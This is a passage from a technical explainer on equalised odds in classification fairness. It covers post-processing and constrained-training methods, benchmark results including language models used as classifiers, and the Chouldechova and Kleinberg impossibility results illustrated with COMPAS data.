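where R* is the ideal score. To find the distance d, take the people in one group with one outcome, and compare the share whose R̂ is above some threshold with the share whose R* is above it. The distance is the largest such difference across all thresholds, groups and outcomes. If it is 0.01, post-processing comes within about 0.028 of the lowest possible loss.

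The theorem compares the adjusted predictor only with other predictors that satisfy equalised odds, so it does not guarantee that the adjusted predictor will be accurate, or nearly as accurate as the original. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend trying better features and more data first, and post-processing only when those are no longer an option.

### Where post-processing fails

Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases where the condition on the score does not hold and post-processing does no better than chance. In their simplest case, the outcome Y, the group A and a single feature X are each 0 or 1, and the two outcomes are equally common. The group matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε and the feature matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, for some small ε. Among people with the same outcome, the feature is independent of the group.

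If ε is 0.05, predicting from the group alone is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and predicting from the feature alone is wrong 10 per cent of the time. When the two predictions disagree, the one based on the group is more likely to be right, so the most accurate yes-or-no predictor uses only the group. It flags everyone in one group and no one in the other, which gives a max-norm violation of 1.

Everyone in a group has the same prediction, so post-processing can equalise this predictor's error rates only by flagging both groups at the same rate regardless of outcome. The result is wrong half the time, whereas a predictor based on the feature alone would have satisfied equalised odds with an error rate of 10 per cent.

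The failure comes from reducing the probabilities to yes or no too early. The true probabilities of a positive outcome in this example are:

| | Feature X = 1 | Feature X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A = 1 | 0.994 | 0.679 |
| Group A = 0 | 0.321 | 0.006 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction depends only on the group. But if the developer still has the probabilities, a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 recovers the fair predictor based on X. The extra information in the probabilities also explains why two theorems appear to contradict each other. Tang and Zhang proved that a predictor trained under equalised odds does at least as well as one that post-processes the best yes-or-no predictor, and often better. Hardt and colleagues' optimality result applies to post-processing the best score, which retains more information than a yes-or-no prediction.

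Keeping the score does not always help, because the model may be too simple to produce a good one. In another of Woodworth and colleagues' examples, the model must be sparse, so it uses only the most predictive input, which is again the group, and leaves the feature out of the score. With ε at 0.05, post-processing this model gives a squared error of 0.25, the same as a constant guess, while a fair sparse model can have an error of at most 0.09.

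Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, training must account for equalised odds. They propose splitting the data in two, using one part to train a model that approximately satisfies the constraint and the other to reduce the remaining violation by post-processing. However, Cruz and Hardt found no sign of these counterexamples in the census and health survey data they tested, perhaps because modern methods produce nearly ideal scores on such data.

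### Putting the constraint into training

Agarwal and colleagues developed a widely used way to train a model under equalised odds. Their reductions approach reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary ones that existing learning algorithms can solve.

The starting point is to combine the error rate and the fairness constraints into one quantity:

L = error rate + Σ λₖ × (amount by which constraint k exceeds its limit).

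Each constraint limits how far one group's FPR or TPR may lie above or below the overall rate. The weights λₖ are penalties, and the algorithm treats choosing them as a game between two players. One player chooses a classifier to make L small, and the other chooses the penalties to make L large. Each round has three steps:

1. The penalty player puts more weight on the constraints that the classifiers so far have violated most.
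2. The classifier player converts these penalties into a cost for each possible error on each training example, and trains a new classifier to minimise the total cost.
3. The algorithm averages all the classifiers and all the penalties so far. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

If the current classifiers have a higher FPR in group B than in group A, the penalties increase the weight of false positives in B and reduce it in A. For example, if the people with a negative outcome in each group make up a quarter of all the data, and the net penalties are 0.05 for B and −0.05 for A, a false positive has a weight of 1 + 0.05/0.25 = 1.2 in group B and 0.8 in group A. The learning algorithm needs only these weights, without any information about fairness or groups.

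The result is a collection of classifiers, and each prediction comes from one of them at random. As with post-processing, random selection can give a better combination of accuracy and fairness than any single classifier. A developer who wants a fixed classifier can try a grid of penalties and keep the best result, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of groups grows, because equalised odds with just four groups requires a search over six dimensions.

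Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data and rounds, the resulting predictor's error approaches the lowest that the chosen type of model can achieve under the constraints. This guarantee does not require an ideal score. How closely the constraints hold for new people depends on the number of training examples in each group and outcome class, so they hold less reliably for small groups.

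The reductions approach also requires people's group membership only during training. Post-processing in its original form requires it for every decision, which may be impossible if nobody records it, or unlawful in some settings. However, with the reductions approach developers have to train many models instead of one, and start again if they choose a different tolerance.

### Many classes and unknown groups

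Later methods extend post-processing to problems with many outcome classes and to cases where the group is unknown when the decision is made. Xian and Zhao's method, LinearPost, handles both and limits the largest gap between any two groups. For each person x, it chooses the class y that minimises

r(x, y) + Σₖ g(x, k) × w(y, k).

Here r(x, y) is the estimated probability that class y is wrong, and g(x, k) is the estimated probability that the person belongs to category k. For equalised odds, each category combines a group and a true outcome, such as "group A and positive", so three groups and four classes make twelve categories. The weights w(y, k) raise or lower the apparent risk of predicting class y for people in category k. If too few people in a category receive class y, a negative weight makes that class more likely. A linear program finds the weights using only the two sets of estimates,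 without additional labelled data.

When a person's group is unknown, the method in effect averages over the possible groups. For example, under demographic parity with two classes, if one group's threshold is 0.6 and the other's is 0.4, someone with a 70 per cent chance of belonging to the first group has a threshold of 0.54.

LinearPost adds a small amount of random noise to the estimated risks to break ties. When the group is known and one group's ROC curve lies above the other's, the equalised-odds solution magnifies this noise for the better-predicted group until its curve meets the other. This deliberately reduces accuracy, as in the worked case. To avoid random decisions, Xian and Zhao suggest removing the noise and tolerating some difference in error rates.

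Poor estimates of risk raise the predictor's error rate, especially if the tolerance is very small. Poor estimates of group membership can make the predictor violate the fairness constraint, so Xian and Zhao recommend calibrating these estimates first if strict fairness is important. For intersecting attributes such as race, sex and age, the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

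### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods give developers more control over how random the decisions are, which criteria they satisfy together, and when to set the tolerance. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the form of the most accurate classifier under a fairness constraint for any number of classes. This classifier does not require people's groups at the time of the decision. It predicts the class with the highest adjusted score β, which is based on the class's probability and corrections for the groups the person might belong to. Ties may have to be broken at random, which makes the exact solution hard to learn from limited data.

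Zhang and colleagues therefore smooth the problem so that the probability of predicting class i is proportional to exp(βᵢ/τ), where βᵢ is the class's adjusted score and τ controls the amount of randomness. If two classes have adjusted scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the classifier predicts the first 73 per cent of the time when τ is 0.1 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time when τ is 0.01. A small τ thus makes decisions almost fixed while keeping the optimal form. They provide a training-time version and a post-processing version, and prove that both approach the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Their tolerance, like Agarwal and colleagues', applies to the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate.

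Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use the ROC geometry to pursue several fairness criteria together. They choose a target FPR and TPR for each group within that group's ROC convex hull, then find a mixture of thresholds that reaches these targets while changing as few of the original predictions as possible. Demographic parity and equalised odds are linear in the FPR and TPR, so they fit into a linear program. Predictive parity is not linear in these rates because the PPV is a ratio, so they fix a value that every group's PPV must be close to, which makes the constraint linear, and repeat the calculation for a range of values.

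On COMPAS and ACSIncome, their method approximately satisfied all three criteria while changing few predictions and keeping the loss of accuracy close to the minimum. Exact equality on all three is generally impossible, so the result depends on the tolerance for each. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, instead put sufficiency first. They give an exact method for finding the most accurate classifier that satisfies sufficiency, and also identify which such classifier comes closest to equalised odds.

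Other work makes the adjustment easier to specify or change. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (2025) expresses group-dependent post-processing as a single linear program in which the developer states how much each group benefits from each result. Equalised odds is one special case. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses one parameter to move all the group thresholds together, so a developer can adjust the balance between fairness and accuracy after training. It does this for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal FPRs, each of which constrains only one rate per group. Fixed thresholds can match one rate across groups, but equalised odds constrains two.

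## What benchmarks using the measure have found

By 2023, hundreds of papers had proposed ways to equalise error rates, and many claimed to improve on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt tested such claims by training 11,000 models. They found that simply taking the most accurate model available and setting a separate threshold for each group matched or beat every other method they tried.

### The datasets and the 20 methods

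Five of the six datasets come from folktables, a software package that builds prediction tasks from records in the American Community Survey, a large census survey. These five use records from 2018. The sixth is the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which covers Americans' use of health care.

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 1.6 million | Income |
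| ACSTravelTime | 1.4 million | Length of daily commute |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 1.1 million | Health insurance coverage |
| ACSMobility | 0.6 million | Change of address |
| ACSEmployment | 2.3 million | Employment |
| MEPS | 49,075 | Ten or more medical visits in a year |

Race was the protected attribute throughout. Cruz and Hardt ran each census task once with the four largest groups (White, Black, Asian and "some other race") and once with only White and Black people. MEPS had three groups: Hispanic, non-Hispanic White and non-White. This gave 11 settings, with 1,000 models in each.

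The 1,000 models were 50 versions of each of 20 methods. Four methods were ordinary learners with no fairness constraint: logistic regression, neural networks, random forests (which average many decision trees) and gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors). The other 16 combined these learners with five fairness techniques. Two of the techniques altered the training data, and the other three, including two versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach, changed the training itself. The 50 versions of each method had randomly chosen training settings, because these settings alone can change a model's fairness considerably.

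Cruz and Hardt left out two popular datasets, COMPAS and German Credit. They avoided COMPAS because earlier work had found measurement biases and label leakage, where the inputs contain information about the outcome that a real predictor would not have. German Credit has only 1,000 people, its data date from 1973 to 1975, and coding errors make it impossible to recover a person's sex. Holding out a fifth of it for testing would leave 200 people, with far fewer in each group and outcome class. COMPAS is still used, including in Jiang and Dobriban's experiments and in two of the 2026 benchmarks described below.

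### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Many earlier comparisons had put post-processing at a disadvantage because the methods did not have to meet the same tolerance, a problem called unequal slack. Researchers usually post-processed a model to make its error rates exactly equal, because popular software had no efficient way to equalise them only partly. Methods that act on the data or the training tend to leave some violation. A predictor with a violation of 0.05 has more freedom than one with a violation of 0, so higher accuracy does not show that its method is better. The linear program for r-relaxed equalised odds solves this problem by post-processing a model to any chosen tolerance.

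Unequal base models also skewed comparisons. If a paper applies its own fairness method to gradient boosting but post-processes a logistic regression, the difference in accuracy may come entirely from the base models. Cruz and Hardt corrected for this with "unprocessing", which keeps a constrained model's scores but gives each group the threshold that minimises the loss, with no limit on the fairness violation. This removes the constraint without retraining and shows how accurate the underlying scores are.

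Suppose model A, trained without a constraint, is 82 per cent accurate and has a violation of 0.30. Model B, trained under a constraint, is 79 per cent accurate and has a violation of 0.05. A is more accurate but B is closer to equalised odds, so neither is clearly better. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 80 per cent, A has the better scores. Post-processing A to a violation of 0.05 then allows a direct comparison with B. If A is still 80 per cent accurate, applying group thresholds to its scores has produced a more accurate model than constrained training did, at the same violation.

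Unprocessing barely changes a model trained without a constraint, because such training tends to calibrate the scores within each group. When scores are calibrated, the best threshold is the same for every group. It equals the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative, which is 0.5 when both errors are equally bad.

### Post-processing matched or beat every other method

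In each setting, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate, ignoring fairness. They post-processed this model to every tolerance from 0 to its own violation, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data. In all 11 settings, the post-processed model matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at each level of violation, within 95 per cent confidence intervals.

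The most accurate model in each of the five main census tasks used gradient boosting, but in three tasks it also used a fairness method. Altering the data to remove correlations with race gave the most accurate scores for commuting and employment, and a version of the reductions approach gave the most accurate scores for changes of address. In this benchmark, group thresholds were therefore enough once the scores were good, but a fairness method sometimes helped to produce good scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing time may be one reason the fairness methods helped. The slower version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting, whereas solving the linear program usually took a few seconds.

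The result agrees with Hardt and colleagues' theorem that post-processing a nearly ideal score is nearly optimal. The evidence is weakest for MEPS, where the confidence intervals were widest, so results described as "matched" there could really differ. Models trained on smaller datasets may also produce scores further from the ideal.

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, meaning rows of recorded facts such as age and education, and left images and text to later work. They took equal error rates as a given goal and did not claim that error rates should be equal.

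### Why the number of groups matters

On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had a violation of 0.38 with four racial groups, which make six pairs to compare, and 0.16 with two groups, which make only one. On each of the other four census tasks, the most accurate model with two groups had a violation below 0.1 before any correction. The violation was below 0.01 on the tasks of predicting employment and changes of address. A benchmark with so little disparity can't show whether a fairness method works, and Cruz and Hardt advise against using those two tasks with only two groups.

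### Four scores for the same predictor

Later benchmarks use several formulas under similar names. Suppose a predictor has an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.80 in one group, and an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.76 in another. Its score depends on the formula:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| Larger of the two gaps (max-norm violation) | 0.10 |
| Average of the two gaps | 0.07 |
| Sum of the two gaps | 0.14 |
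| One minus the average of the two ratios, smaller rate to larger | 0.275 |

*AdFair-CLIP* (2025) tests chest X-ray models across race and gender, using the largest disparities in TPR and FPR. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) uses the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps. With two groups, the max-norm violation lies between the average and the sum of these gaps, so either gives a rough estimate of it, but the ratio formula does not. The abbreviation "EOD" is also ambiguous, since it can stand for equalised odds difference or for equal opportunity difference, which is the TPR gap alone.

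### Later tests on tabular data

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here repeats the whole experiment, but several test parts of it. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic records generated under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what the data can reveal about any one person. Post-processing reduced disparities more consistently than changing the data or the training did, except for one variant designed to keep the scores calibrated, which had widely varying results.

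*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight fairness methods for ordinary classifiers on six tasks, each with two groups. The tasks used COMPAS (6,172 people), a credit-default dataset (30,000) and Adult (48,842), the older census dataset that ACSIncome was designed to replace. The paper measured unfairness as the average of the TPR and FPR gaps. Equalised-odds post-processing had the smallest average gap in four of the six tasks, but it often lowered accuracy. For race in COMPAS, it cut the average gap from 0.257 to 0.030 and accuracy from 64.6 to 60.5 per cent. A method that adjusts correlations in the training data cut the gap to 0.054 with 64.3 per cent accuracy. This comparison again has the problem of unequal slack, because nobody post-processed the model to a gap of 0.054 and measured its accuracy there.

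*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested Fairlearn's post-processing tool in eight evaluations, with less favourable results. The equalised-odds constraint reduced the largest gap in 15 of 21 combinations of model and evaluation, and increased it in the other six. The table shows the gap before and after applying the constraint in five of the evaluations.

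| Data and groups | Records | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 6,172 | 0.701 → 0.654 | 0.686 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| Census income, race | 100,000 | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.732 → 0.836 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Law school, race | 18,692 | 0.543 → 0.060 | not tested | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| MEPS, race | 15,830 | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.053 → 0.071 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
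| Farm loans, business type | 15,845 | 0.005 → 0.047 | not tested | 0.073 → 0.177 |

The extreme values for COMPAS come from very small groups. The test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and an error rate based on one person can only be 0 or 1. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the initial gap for gradient boosting from 1.000 to 0.296.

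The random forests probably did badly because Narla chose the thresholds on the training data, as Fairlearn's documented examples do. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so thresholds that work on its training scores may not work for new people. Narla checked this for demographic parity by choosing the thresholds on separate data, and the random forest's gap on MEPS fell from 0.086 to 0.037. With thresholds chosen on the training data, it had risen to 0.253.

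Cruz and Hardt avoided both problems by using only large racial groups in the census tasks and choosing thresholds on separate validation data. Narla also did not compare post-processing with other fairness methods, so the two sets of results do not conflict. Narla's results show that a standard tool can increase disparity in ordinary use, especially when there is little to begin with. In the farm loan data, only about 5 per cent of borrowers defaulted, so the TPRs are based on few cases and chance may account for some of the increase.

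### Images and medical scans

Medical imaging offers some evidence that thresholds matter outside tabular data. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models at one hospital. With a shared threshold, FPRs differed significantly between racial groups, but the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly in any model. Groups with a lower FPR usually had a lower TPR too. This is expected if the groups had similar ROC curves but the threshold put them at different points, as happened with COMPAS. The paper concludes that auditors should examine each group's threshold before the model.

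*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that reduces disparity during training. The method finds the group whose ill patients receive the lowest scores and the group whose healthy patients receive the highest, and penalises the model for both. It was tested on 3,300 eye scans and 82,282 chest X-rays, with groups defined by age, race and sex, and disparity was measured with the ratio formula. For race, disparity fell from 0.398 to 0.249 on the eye scans and from 0.316 to 0.174 on the X-rays. The AUC dropped by less than 0.01 on both. All five methods used for comparison also changed the training, so the experiment does not show whether group thresholds would have done as well.

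Medical image reconstruction, which comes before diagnosis, offers less room for improvement. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) applied an equalised-odds constraint to reconstruction models. The median improvement in fairness between the sexes was 16.5 per cent, which the study calls modest.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, used over 10,000 GPU hours to compare fairness methods on seven image datasets. They tuned the unconstrained baseline as carefully as the fairness methods, and found that most of those methods did not reliably beat it. Cruz and Hardt made the same point about unequal base models in another field. The benchmark's equalised-odds score runs from 0 to 100 and higher is better, so it is not on the same scale as a violation. The table gives that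 score for three datasets, with accuracy (for faces) or AUC (for skin images) in brackets.

| | CelebA faces, by sex | HAM10000 skin lesions, by age | Fitz17k skin images, by skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 200,000 | 10,000 | 17,000 |
| Tuned baseline | 81.9 (86.6) | 86.8 (88.4) | 94.9 (89.7) |
| Training penalty (GapReg) | 93.9 (85.6) | 98.2 (85.0) | 95.5 (89.6) |
| Adjustment by group after training (OxonFair) | 78.1 (86.5) | 99.3 (88.5) | 99.3 (89.6) |

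On both sets of skin images, adjusting the trained model by group made error rates nearly equal and barely changed AUC, much as Cruz and Hardt would predict. It did not do so on CelebA. Tan and colleagues chose the version of each method by its accuracy in each group rather than by equalised odds, so the method may be capable of a better result on CelebA.

The same benchmark covers models that answer questions about images. On CelebA, LLaVA-1.6 34B scored 97.4 for equalised odds but was 44.8 per cent accurate on a yes-or-no question, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Llama 4 Scout scored 84.8 and was 83.7 per cent accurate. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently fairer, because gaps in accuracy often persisted or widened. However, the largest model in each of the four families scored better on average for equalised odds than the smallest.

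### Language models as classifiers

Researchers use language models on tabular data by turning each row into a sentence and asking for a prediction. *DecodingTrust* (2023) did this with 200 people from the Adult dataset, asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether each person earned over $50,000 a year. It reports the max-norm violation for two groups at a time, using test sets where both groups had the same base rate.

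| | Sex | Race (White, Black) | Age (above, below average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

These samples are small. With 50 people in each combination of group and outcome, and errors in about 30 per cent of cases, chance alone would produce a violation of about 0.10 on average, and of more than 0.20 one time in 20. The GPT-4 figures for sex and race are hard to explain by chance, but the GPT-3.5 figures are less conclusive.

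*DecodingTrust* also reports an equalised odds violation of 0.95 for GPT-4, which appears to come from a test set where every man and no woman had a high income. The true positive rate is then undefined for women and the false positive rate is undefined for men, so the figure has no clear meaning.

The examples in the prompt had a large effect on GPT-4's violation. It was 0.12 with 32 examples in which men and women were equally likely to have high incomes, and 0.34 when all the men in the examples had high incomes and none of the women did.

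Li and colleagues tested newer models on Adult. They report the TPR gap and the average of the TPR and FPR gaps, so the FPR gap is twice the average minus the TPR gap. The larger of the two gaps is approximately the max-norm violation. These are the results for men and women with no examples in the prompt and no fairness method.

| | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
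| Ordinary classifiers (average of four) | 84.9% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.8% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4% | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0% | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The ordinary classifiers were both the most accurate and the closest to equalised odds, but they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the language models were given none. Stronger language models have appeared since, so the figures for the models tested don't show the limits of the technology.

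The contrast was sharper for race in COMPAS. GPT-4o-mini was about as accurate as the ordinary classifiers (64.3 against 64.6 per cent), but its violation was about 0.78, compared with 0.28 for the classifiers. Li and colleagues then searched for sets of examples that would make the language model's predictions fairer. The best set reduced its violation to about 0.19, with an accuracy of 60.4 per cent. Post-processed ordinary classifiers had almost the same accuracy, 60.5 per cent, but a violation of about 0.04.

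Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, often using test sets with equal numbers in each group and outcome class. When Li and colleagues replaced balanced samples of 512 people from Adult with random ones, the average of the TPR and FPR gaps rose by 36.2 per cent. They attribute the rise to the unequal proportions in real data, but TPR and FPR are calculated within each group and outcome class, so changing the proportions should not alter the true rates. Chance probably explains part of the rise, because a balanced sample has 128 high-earning women and a random one has only about 20, which makes their measured TPR much noisier and tends to widen the gap.

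How a benchmark handles unusable answers can also affect the measured gap. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses the max-norm formula for White and Black people, and calculates accuracy only from answers that a program can interpret. If it calculates the violation the same way, and a model gives more unusable answers about one group, the gap may not reflect how the model treats everyone in that group.

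A small gap can also come from a model that has stopped making useful predictions. *TrustLDM* (2026) tests language models that fill in text in varying orders instead of always writing from left to right. One of them, LLaDA, was 61.2 per cent accurate on average in the fairness task, but only 50.5 per cent when the testers added a short suffix. With the suffix, its answers may be little better than coin tosses, which satisfy equalised odds.

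## Why equal error rates conflict with calibration and predictive parity

Separate thresholds can equalise groups' error rates, but they can also reduce accuracy. When base rates differ, equal error rates normally make positive predictions more reliable in one group than in the other. In the earlier lending example, a predictor with identical error rates in both groups had a PPV of 0.80 in one and 0.50 in the other. Chouldechova showed that this difference follows from the arithmetic of the confusion matrix. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores.

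### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The predictor flags a share 1 − FNR of those with a positive outcome and a share FPR of those with a negative one, so

true positives = (1 − FNR) × p × N

false positives = FPR × (1 − p) × N.

The PPV is the share of flagged people who are true positives. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. At a PPV of 0.75, for example, there is one false positive for every three true positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the number of true positives gives the same ratio in terms of the error rates:

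FPR × (1 − p) / ((1 − FNR) × p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Solving for the FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The identity holds for any predictor that makes at least one correct positive prediction, whatever information it uses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the factor p/(1 − p) differs between them, so their FPRs must differ in the same proportion.

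For COMPAS, the identity splits the disparity in false positives into three parts. These figures come from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| FPR (product of the three) | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.91 |

The difference in base rates alone would make the FPR for Black defendants 1.63 times that for white defendants. Black defendants' slightly higher PPV reduces this ratio, but their higher TPR increases it by more.

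The rounded base rates of 51 and 39 per cent also give a ratio of 1.63. Suppose the PPV and the TPR are both 0.65 in two groups of 10,000 people with these base rates. In the first group, 5,100 people have a positive outcome and the predictor flags 3,315 of them. These are 65 per cent of everyone flagged, so the predictor also flags 1,785 of the 4,900 people with a negative outcome, which is an FPR of 0.36. In the second group, there are 2,535 true positives, and 1,365 false positives among the 6,100 people with a negative outcome, which is an FPR of 0.22. Predictive parity holds exactly, but the max-norm violation is 0.14, the difference between the two FPRs.

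Matsui Smola and Smola show that PPV, FPR and FNR can all match across groups with different base rates only if the predictor makes no false positives or no true positives. This condition is slightly wider than perfect prediction, which is often given as the only exception apart from equal base rates, for example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A predictor that flags half of the positive cases in each group and nobody else is imperfect, but it has a PPV of 1, an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 0.5 in both groups. Few predictors of human behaviour avoid false positives altogether, so this exception rarely helps.

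### Which rate gives way

A developer can choose which of the three rates to leave unequal. Chouldechova sets out the options, and their consequences for COMPAS can be calculated from the identity. This table keeps the recorded rates for white defendants and changes only the rates for Black defendants.

| | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, as recorded | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
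| Black defendants, as recorded | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Black defendants, with equal PPV and FPR | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Black defendants, with equal PPV and FNR | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Black defendants, with equal FPR and FNR | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

If the PPVs were kept equal while the FPRs were equalised, the predictor would miss about two-thirds of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. Chouldechova warns that equalising one error rate can reduce the disparity among people who do not reoffend but increase it among those who do, or the reverse. She suggests that letting the PPVs differ may sometimes be better, and notes that a different cut-off for each group can achieve this. Allowing even a small difference in PPV makes a wide range of error rates possible.

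### Other cut-offs and similar criminal records

COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at every cut-off of 4 or higher, so the identity explains why its error rates were unequal at all of these cut-offs, including high ones. Chouldechova adds that a high cut-off conflicts with the reasons for using these tools. It misses more reoffenders, and missing one is estimated to cost from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

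The same pattern appears in simulated data, where flawed records cannot explain it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups of equal size, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent and a calibrated score. The gap in error rates did not close at any threshold.

Longer criminal records among Black defendants do not fully explain the COMPAS gap in false positive rates. In both groups, false positives were more common among people with more previous offences, but Chouldechova found that the gap persisted among defendants with few previous offences, including those charged only with a misdemeanour, the least serious category. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were about 2.65 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced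 this ratio to 1.72, so these factors account for only part of the gap.

Conversely, equal false positive rates overall do not guarantee equal rates among people with similar records, as Chouldechova pointed out in the first draft of her paper. Someone who wants equal error rates therefore has to decide how finely to divide the population.

### From error rates to penalties

A false positive matters because of what follows from it. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives the minimum penalty to everyone labelled low-risk and the maximum to everyone labelled high-risk. The average penalty for Black defendants then exceeds the average for white defendants by

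(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

among people who do not reoffend, and by

(maximum − minimum) × (FNR for white defendants − FNR for Black defendants)

among people who do. If the minimum is no jail time and the maximum is 12 months, ProPublica's error rates give a difference of 2.6 months among people who do not reoffend and 2.4 months among those who do. A Black defendant who would not reoffend is also 1.9 times as likely to go to jail as a white defendant who would not.

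Chouldechova examined the effect under realistic penalties by applying Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges to the Broward County defendants. Pennsylvania law permits courts to use risk tools in sentencing. She tried the all-or-nothing policy and one that raises the sentence in equal steps from the lowest COMPAS score to the highest. Under both, Black defendants would have received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same later outcome, at every level of charge except the most serious, where there were few cases. The data did not contain everything the Pennsylvania rules require, so she assumed the same prior-record score for everyone.

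These are hypothetical policies, and the conclusion depends on a high score bringing a harsher penalty. Some tools instead direct help to people at high risk. Chouldechova gives the example of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which American federal courts use to plan supervision aimed at reducing reoffending. If the extra attention is a benefit, people whom the tool wrongly rates as low-risk lose out.

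### The theorem for scores

Many tools report a probability and leave the decision to somebody else. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore state three conditions that apply to the score itself:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share s of the people with score s have a positive outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.
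- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration matters to whoever uses the score. If people with a score of 0.6 reoffended more often in one group than in the other, a judge would have reason to treat the same score differently depending on the defendant's group. The balance conditions matter to the people being scored, because when they are violated, people who behave alike receive systematically different scores depending on their group.

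The theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. It has a short proof that uses only averages.

1. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate. If 100 people in a group have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them have a positive outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. The two totals match at every score, so they match for the whole group. Dividing by the size of the group gives an average score of p.
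2. Let x be the average score among people with a negative outcome, and y the average among people with a positive one. The group's average score is the weighted average of the two, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. Rearranging gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).
3. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) takes two different values, and x cannot equal both multiples of 1 − y unless 1 − y is zero. Then y is 1 and x is 0. Scores cannot go above 1 or below 0, so everyone with a positive outcome must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

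Suppose two groups have base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, and people with a positive outcome have an average score of 0.6 in both. Calibration then requires people with a negative outcome to have an average score of 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second.

The equation in step 2 resembles Chouldechova's identity. The average score x among people with a negative outcome replaces the FPR, and the shortfall 1 − y among people with a positive outcome replaces the FNR. In both results, the conflict arises because p/(1 − p) differs between the groups.

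Better modelling cannot remove the conflict, because the theorem applies even to scores equal to each person's true probability of a positive outcome. It covers scores from human judges as well as algorithms, and scores that take group membership into account. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a version for approximate equality.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee them. If both groups have a base rate of 50 per cent, a score of 0.5 for everyone meets all three. A score that predicts perfectly in one group and is 0.5 for everyone in the other is also calibrated, but it fails to meet all three. The average score among people with a positive outcome is 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

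### Weaker forms of calibration

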